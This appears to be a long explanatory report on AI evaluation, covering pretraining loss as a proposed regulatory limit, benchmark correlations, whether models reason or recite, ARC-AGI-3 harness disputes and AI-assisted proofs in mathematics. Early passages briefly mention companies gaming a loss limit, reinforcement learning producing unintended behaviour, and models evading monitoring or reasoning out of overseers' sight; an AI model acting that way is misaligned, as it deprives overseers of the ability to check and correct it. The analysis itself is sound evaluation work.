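The first three have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so doesn't affect this loss. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of this. Their losses were nearly identical, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

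Kaplan had two further objections, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A company could avoid the limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

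Both scientists would use loss alongside other measures, but they disagree about how much weight to give it. Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep tracking loss, along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki regards reinforcement learning as mostly drawing out abilities the model gained in pretraining. On that view, GPT-4o's loss correctly indicated that a model like o1 was possible.

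That may be true, but it doesn't help much with setting a limit. Nobody could have worked out from a loss of 0.904 that the same quality of pretraining would support scores of both 127 and 149. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who wants to know what a finished model can do has to test it. Loss is more useful as a warning that a new model may have abilities for which nobody has yet written a test. One reason to take that warning seriously, according to Kaplan, is that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where people could monitor it.

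### Do these measures reflect one underlying ability?

The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a rise of about five points on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, not far from METR's 3.6. Different benchmarks also tend to rank models in similar ways, and a general factor, like the *g* factor in people, appears in the scores. This agreement does not by itself show that all these tests measure one thing, general intelligence.

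Correlation alone can't show this, because larger models trained on more text tend to improve at everything. If the amount of training accounts for 90% of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated abilities, their correlation will be 0.9 across models with different amounts of training, but zero among models with the same amount.

A general factor can also come from many small skills. If there are 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random, any two tests will share about 36 skills. Their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6 (36 divided by 60), although no general ability exists.

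Training data might also explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models trained on different collections of text scored higher on benchmarks whose words were more common in their training text. If many benchmarks use the same sort of language as the web pages that models learn from, training on those pages could raise scores on all of them.

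Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence than correlations. If models had a single ability, training that raised a model's score on one test should raise its scores on the others in proportion. The studies of contamination found cases where models trained on reworded questions from a benchmark improved on that benchmark but not on related ones. Reinforcement learning has had much broader effects, but METR's results suggest that it has helped more with tasks a computer can check than with those that require judgment. Models therefore seem to have several abilities that usually improve together, though one can improve without the others.

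An index is good enough for many purposes whether or not it corresponds to anything inside the model. It can predict how a new model will do on a test it hasn't taken, as long as that model resembles the old ones. The prediction is least reliable when developers change how they train models. Someone who assumed in 2024 that models with the same pretraining loss were equally capable would have underestimated o1 by about 15 points, more than a year's progress at the current rate.

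## Does a correct answer show that a model reasoned?

Many benchmarks have "reasoning" in their names, but a model can answer correctly by reasoning, remembering the answer, using a shortcut or guessing. Researchers try to tell these apart by altering familiar problems and checking whether the model still solves them. The results are harder to interpret than they look, partly because people also do worse when a problem's wording or subject changes.

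### What counts as reasoning?

Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences. In *deduction*, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If every train on a line stops at Leeds and this train is on that line, it will stop at Leeds. *Induction* means generalising from examples. If the last fifty trains stopped at Leeds, the next one probably will too. *Abduction* means looking for the best explanation of an observation. If the platform is empty at rush hour, perhaps the trains aren't running, though it could also be a public holiday.

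We can ask whether a system's conclusions are right and, separately, whether it reaches them by a procedure that would also work in other cases. Burnell and colleagues mostly ask the first question, because they assess what a system can do and not how it does it. But they add that "automatic pattern matching" would not usually count as reasoning, which is a point about how a system reaches its conclusions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a *novel* goal. It requires novelty to exclude memorised solutions.

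A table can give right answers without a method that works on new problems, just as the noughts-and-crosses program only looked up recorded moves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table up to 12 × 12, which doesn't include the answer to 13 × 12.

The same system can rely on stored answers at one time and a general method at another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment with a neural network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples. With further training it learned a general method and then lost the memorised answers. Someone who tested it only on the training examples would have missed the change.

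### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a table. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. Block supposed that a large team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and that a simple machine stores the list. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one and types its next line. It would therefore pass an hour-long version of Turing's test.

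Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. If he was right, no amount of sensible conversation guarantees that a system is intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces its replies. Block would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, but he wanted to rule out at least one kind of process.

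One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". Block replied with the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own by copying each grandmaster's moves on the other's board. Most people would stop thinking he was a genius when they found out, so the ordinary idea of intelligence already takes some account of method.

Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimated that it would have to store 10^1500 conversations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that even a table of every 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10^400 entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block answered that this doesn't matter for refuting a *definition* of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, since a definition has to hold in imaginary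 cases too.

Behaviourists, who define mental abilities by what a system does or would do, have a different reply. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence, so there is no need to look inside. One could extend this argument by letting the conversation run past the hour, when the machine would have nothing left to say. Block had considered this and pointed out that people can't talk forever either. He conceded that human language abilities might have no limit if we ignored death, boredom and finite memory. But he argued that deciding what to ignore requires a theory of what goes on inside the head, which behaviourists wanted to avoid.

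In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) disputes the claim that the table is unintelligent. If a program accurately modeled a human mind, he argues, an automatic process could convert it into a giant table that gave the same replies for an hour, with no team of writers. McDermott thinks we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the program. He also thinks that picturing a clerk who looks things up misleads people, who should consider the whole table instead. He may be right about intelligence in general, but his argument doesn't help us tell whether a procedure carries over to new cases, because a printed table of logarithms can't supply a missing entry, even if a very clever program calculated the others.

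No language model can have stored a reply to every possible conversation, so one that copes with a wide range of unexpected questions must be doing more than retrieving complete answers. It might still rely heavily on memory. Block suggested that a fairly small table of stored replies, combined with some conversational tricks, could do about as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. A single benchmark covers far less than open conversation does. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and any modern model could store them all, so a perfect score on a test of these sums can't show whether the model knows how to add.

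### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a person knows how to do, from *performance*, what the person does on a particular occasion. Someone who adds up 500 numbers by hand will probably make a mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. An AI model's test score can either overstate or understate its competence.

A competent model can be marked wrong because of how it formats its answer. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, describe a common way to mark maths problems automatically. The marking program looks for "The final answer is" followed by a number, and if it can't find that, it takes the last number in the response. If a model wrote "The total is 40, and I checked it in 2 ways", the program would record the answer as 2.

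A model can also answer correctly without being able to reason. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. For example, "penguins can fly" follows from "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds", even though real penguins can't fly. The models did better when the conclusions that followed were ones they judged true in the real world, and the conclusions that didn't follow were ones they judged false. A model that ignored the premises and judged the conclusion by general knowledge would therefore get many ordinary logic questions right.

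### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

To separate general skill from familiarity, Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks that models did fairly well and changed one of the rules. One task was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. We normally count in base 10 and carry when a column reaches ten. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt to base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and we carry at nine. For example, 45 + 37 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9, because 5 + 7 is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1.

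A model might fail because it hadn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. The table shows how GPT-4 did in 2023 when told to work step by step. Each base had 1,000 addition problems.

| Base | Easier question about the rule | Addition, no examples | Addition, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
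| 9 | 90% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This suggests that it relied partly on similar sums in its training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be slightly harder because the totals tend to have more digits, but that could hardly explain a drop of 60 percentage points.

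The last column shows that GPT-4 was more competent at base-9 addition than its first attempt suggested. After 16 worked examples, it got 88.4% of the sums right. It can't have learned the answers to 1,000 sums from 16 examples, so it must have already had much of the necessary skill or picked it up very quickly. But it still made far more mistakes than in base 10, and the improvement was levelling off.

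GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time when judging whether a four-move chess opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It answered every question about the new starting positions correctly, so the low score came from failing to apply the change rather than from misunderstanding it. Replacing true premises with false ones in the logic questions had a smaller effect, lowering its score from 80 to 67 out of 81.

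Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did better on a normal task also tended to do better on the altered version, so the normal scores were informative even though they overstated how general the skills were. These results are now dated, since GPT-4 was released in March 2023, before models were trained to work through problems at length.

### School maths with the details changed

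*GSM-Symbolic* made much smaller changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular school maths test, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals. They also made some problems longer and added irrelevant details to others.

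One of these reads roughly as follows. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier. The table gives four of them, including two of the strongest.

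| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant conditions added | One irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The paper's hypothesis that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning, and instead imitate steps from their training data, attracted a lot of attention, but the second column of scores supports it only weakly. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. By the formula given earlier, a score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could be due to chance. The 5,000 new problems don't remove this uncertainty, because they are versions of the same 100 stories.

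Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact, and on that assumption most of the drops were statistically significant. In an appendix, they accept that the drops would not be significant under the assumptions of some critics, who treat both sets of problems as samples. Długosz and colleagues reanalysed 20 of the models with a method that allows for some stories being harder than others, and found significant changes in only eight.

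They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid. Adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. In five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other ways of presenting the worked examples. Two of these had the model write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. There may still have been a small drop, since 100 stories are too few to detect one. But these results don't support a general claim that language models can't reason. Some models seem to have had trouble with arithmetic, and others with keeping track of which number belonged to what.

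The irrelevant details had a much larger effect, which Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine. GPT-4o lost 32 points, too many to be due to chance. The models may have assumed, as a pupil might, that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason, since every number in a school problem usually matters. If that were the only cause, examples should have helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved problems in which the solution ignored an irrelevant detail, but Llama 3 8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Those two models, at least, seem to have had real difficulty working out what was relevant.

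Some of the problems may also be ambiguous. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tried three methods of solving GSM-Symbolic problems, with and without computer code, and found some problems that none of them solved. It recommends giving these problems to people to see whether the errors come from the model or the question.

More recent models handle changes to school maths problems much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Adding distracting context made performance collapse in only one model, GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024. The stronger models also mostly handled changes in format and wording.

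Harder problems can still expose weaknesses. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), published in July, reports that leading models lost accuracy on altered versions of olympiad-style problems. The alterations included renaming variables, moving the same mathematics to a different setting, adding plausible but irrelevant information, and removing a premise so that the problem had no solution. The published drops were chosen to show that such changes can disrupt a model, so they don't show how often that happens. Together, the two studies suggest that a model becomes robust on easy problems first, a pattern that is more likely if robustness is a matter of degree than if models either reason or don't.

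### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles. They chose puzzles because the difficulty could be raised step by step without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

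As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) summarises the results, the models started well but deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks, breaking rules or repeating positions. They also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard for them. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models without a long chain of thought often did better. The Apple researchers then gave the models the steps of the solution method, so that they only had to carry them out. This made no meaningful difference on either the Tower of Hanoi or a puzzle about jumping checkers.

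The first objection is that the full answers were too long for many models of the time to write. A 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, so even at five tokens per move, a complete list would run to more than 160,000 tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a short program that would print the moves. In a preliminary test, accuracy was very high, and the answers took under 5,000 tokens.

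This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they had worked it out. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could have memorized the program. The limit on length also can't explain why the models began to have trouble at around eight disks, where the solution has only 255 moves.

Small slips might explain that. The puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right, so even with a tiny error rate, the chance of failure grows with each move. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake.

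| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The score collapses even though the model does the same thing on every move, so a sudden collapse is not evidence that the model has switched from reasoning to something else. Slips would also explain why giving the models the method didn't help, since they may have known it already. The Apple researchers themselves describe the problem as one of executing logical steps. The remaining dispute is whether a system that knows a method but can't follow it for a thousand steps is failing at reasoning or at something more like bookkeeping.

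Keeping track of moves properly includes noticing mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model working without an extended chain of thought. Its first 22 moves were correct, but it then put a large disk on a smaller one and produced 40 more invalid moves. Its answer ended after 63 moves with a claim that the puzzle was solved, though a solution takes at least 127. A person might also lose track at that point, but would probably notice a large disk sitting on a smaller one.

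The second objection is that the original analysis counted models as failing puzzles that have no solution. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple researchers responded by restricting the analysis to smaller puzzles. They maintained that their main findings still held, because most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves.

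An 11-move puzzle is too short for occasional slips or a limit on output length to explain failure. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve it about 99% of the time. But the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives the next move, whereas river crossing requires a search for moves that don't break a constraint later. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the tests using only solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Those boats must have held at least four, which allows one short pattern of crossings to be repeated for any number of pairs. The same study found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when asked for the solution a few moves at a time.

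The models of early 2025 therefore had real difficulty following long procedures and checking constraints, but the original paper exaggerated it. The same limits may not apply now. By November 2026, public models were completing some software tasks that take skilled people more than 20 hours and involve many more dependent steps than an 11-move puzzle. They can also write and run a program when a list of moves would be too long.

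### People are affected by wording too

Psychologists have known for decades that people reason better about some subjects than others. The best-known example is a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other? The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break it.

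If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people think about permission using learned patterns rather than general rules of logic. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found similar content effects in language models. Burnell and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the form of a task can raise or lower scores for people and AI, and they recommend testing each ability with several kinds of task.

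A drop in score after a change of wording doesn't prove that a system can't reason, because most people's scores drop too. A more sensible conclusion is that people can reason but often rely on familiar patterns, and the same could be true of models. Wu and colleagues suggest one difference between people and models. They expect that people who did badly at first could adapt to a new rule if they had enough time. That is plausible for base-9 addition, but they didn't test it, and many people stick to the wrong cards in Wason's puzzle however long they have.

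Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly say that changing the names in a problem would affect a pupil who really understood the maths less than it affected the models. They may be right, but they give no results from pupils. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of a model's drop in score comes from a weakness specific to models and how much from the altered problems being harder for everyone.

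### How to read a drop in score

If a model understands an altered problem and the problem is no harder than the original, a lower score on it shows that the original score overstated how general the model's skill was. GPT-4 scored 98% on two-digit addition in base 10, but anyone who concluded that it could add two-digit numbers in any base would have been wrong, whatever the reason for its errors.

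Despite the drop, the remaining score is evidence that the model had some general skill. GPT-4o solved 63% of the kiwi problems, and it couldn't have retrieved ready-made answers to thousands of newly generated problems. It may have solved some by recognising the type of problem and filling in the numbers, but that procedure still carries over to new cases, even if it fails when a number is irrelevant.

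Nor does the size of the drop reveal how much a model relied on memory. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the original questions and solves the rest by a general method that works with probability g. If the altered problems are equally hard and it has memorised none of them, its scores will be

original = m + (1 − m) × g

altered = g

If the model gets 95% on the original and 80% on the altered version, then m, the share of answers it had memorised, is (0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 75%. Its score drops by only 15 points because the general method would have got most of the memorised answers right anyway.

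A model whose score doesn't drop on altered problems may have a general method, or it may have trained on similar alterations. The GSM-Symbolic templates and problems have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained newer models on them, deliberately or not. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* therefore suggests generating unpublished variations. A steady score on those would be better evidence that the model's method generalizes, though only to the kinds of change the testers thought to make.

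## Do new and unsolved problems test reasoning better?

A model can pass a test from memory only if somebody has already worked out the answers and written them down. Researchers have therefore turned to new puzzles that they keep private and to questions that nobody has answered. In 2026, AI systems went from failing almost completely at one set of new puzzles to outperforming people on it, and they solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They can't have remembered those answers, but it is harder to tell how much their success depended on the software around the model, practice on similar problems, or repeated attempts.

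### Three generations of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns, which is how he defines intelligence. In the first two generations, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle with only two solved examples, in which light blue diamonds appear symmetrically around red line segments. The test-taker has to draw the diamonds around different red lines and get every cell correct.

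| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles with more steps | Games without instructions |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| GPT-6.2's score, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The first generation of puzzles remained hard for AI systems for about five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and making language models larger hardly helped. Scores rose in 2024, when competitors began to retrain their models briefly on each puzzle's examples and OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models.

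The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, kept the test puzzles private, but it now thinks this wasn't enough. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both generations, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. That is the standard ARC-AGI colour code, but the prompt didn't mention the code or the name of the test. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data. It still had no stored answers to the private puzzles, but it had probably been trained on many of the same type.

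### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, ls20, the player moves a block through a maze while carrying a symbol that must match the one at the goal. Certain tiles rotate or recolour the symbol, and every move uses energy. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that assumed it could reuse refuelling stations, went back to an empty one and ran out of energy.

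The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them. It considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. Ten people tried each game. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. An AI that takes a actions scores

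min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, and one that needs 20 scores 25%. The foundation stops an AI at five times the human number, so one that needs 100 gets nothing. Only actions count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them, but trying things at random greatly lowers its score.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches people on the first three levels but can't finish the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. A system that finishes all five levels with about 1.6 times as many actions as people also scores 40%. The total score therefore doesn't show whether a system learned slowly or failed to understand the later levels.

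The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a typical person could finish them all.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in another, the provider adapter. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits which harness each model used, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the adapter result.

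In the standard harness, a model can carry only its own written notes from one move to the next. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
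|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping a record of the game so far. More reasoning made the runs cheaper in most cases, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves.

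In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who didn't complete the level, so if anything the comparison favors humans. But people were much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's run cost about $315 per game if it covered the 55 games in that private set.

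Such low action counts are good evidence that Astra figured out how the games worked. A system relying on trial and error would have used many more moves than a person, and the designers had checked that random play would almost never complete any level after the first.

### Which harness counts?

When it launched the games, the foundation refused to use specially built harnesses for its official scores, because designers can put their own understanding of a game into them. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. The same harness didn't help on another game, where the model scored 0% with or without it.

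OpenAI objected in August that the official test disadvantaged its models by discarding their reasoning after each move. OpenAI measured 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its own settings, compared with an official score of 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that a harness made for the benchmark was not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if the company reported them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

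Readers still need to compare scores from the same harness. Many reports of Astra's launch set its 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, but they admit that its built-in tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. They recommend, at a minimum, giving the same tools to the people it is compared with.

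By that standard, the adapter seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing Astra with people. Someone playing a game remembers what they were thinking a move ago, whereas a model in the standard harness has to rely on its notes. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions, and for testing how well a model chooses what to write down.

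A harness that lets the model write and run code gives it a tool the human players didn't have. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema.

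Schema is meant for unfamiliar environments in general, and the model has to discover the rules of each game. But Schema's human designers supplied the method of forming a hypothesis, testing it against the evidence, and revising it when a prediction fails. Removing the step that stops a plan after a failed prediction lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on ten of the hardest games from 72.9% to 52.4%. Who supplied the method may not matter to a company that wants a job done, but it matters when judging whether the model reasons, because knowing to test one's beliefs in this way is a large part of what the games were meant to measure.

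### Is it reasoning or eyesight?

People see these games as pictures, while a model may receive the same screen as 4,096 numbers. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that perception, not planning, limits scores. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of the game ls20 with the screen presented in different ways.

| What the model received | Actions used |
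|---|---|
| Numbers only | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
| A picture and a description of the objects | 12 |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6 |

A person needs about 10. The difference between the first two rows is striking, but Banwait tried each version only once, with one model on one easy level.

Banwait's other evidence is weaker. An agent built on an open model lost 40.6 points on the public games, and 72% of that loss came from levels it never completed. Banwait read the agent's records and attributes those failures to misperception. But the mistakes included wrong beliefs about what objects did and whether a game could be won, which look at least as much like reasoning errors as perception errors. Turning on the agent's perception aid raised its score on the public games only from 59.4% to 63.5%.

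The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that neither perception nor the format of the screen can be what holds models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 could get 97.1% on a game with the right harness. This doesn't quite follow, because the Duke harness let the model use code to process earlier screens, which may have made up for poor perception. The question remains unsettled, but at least some of the scores below 1% in March probably understated how well the models could reason once they knew what was on the screen.

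### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and repeated the warning when Astra came close to that score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

The scoring also leaves out what a system learned before the test. Chollet's formula for intelligence accounts for prior knowledge and training, but the scoring for the games counts only the actions taken during play. A model that had practised on a million similar games could therefore look like a very fast learner. The foundation suspects models had this kind of practice for the earlier puzzles, and outsiders can't rule it out for the games.

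DiG-bench, released in August 2026, also requires the player to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, but it uses short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. Its creators reported that the strongest model they tested won 71.4% of games. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra, in a basic harness at maximum effort, won 19 of the 21 public games. So Astra's ability to discover rules extends beyond coloured grids, though it may still be limited to games.

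### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike an invented puzzle, whose designer knows the answer, an open problem has no known answer that someone could leak or a model could have memorised.

The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians have extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even integers, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow mathematicians' estimates of their distribution.

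In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had shown that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, as the hypothesis requires, up from 41.6%. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts of these zeros lie between 0 and 1, and had ruled out zeros in a region next to 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new proof rules them out in a strip of constant width.

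On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis after about six weeks of work with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was valid and proved the right statement.

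The October proof was part of a much larger release. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the 372 problems come with proofs that a computer can check.

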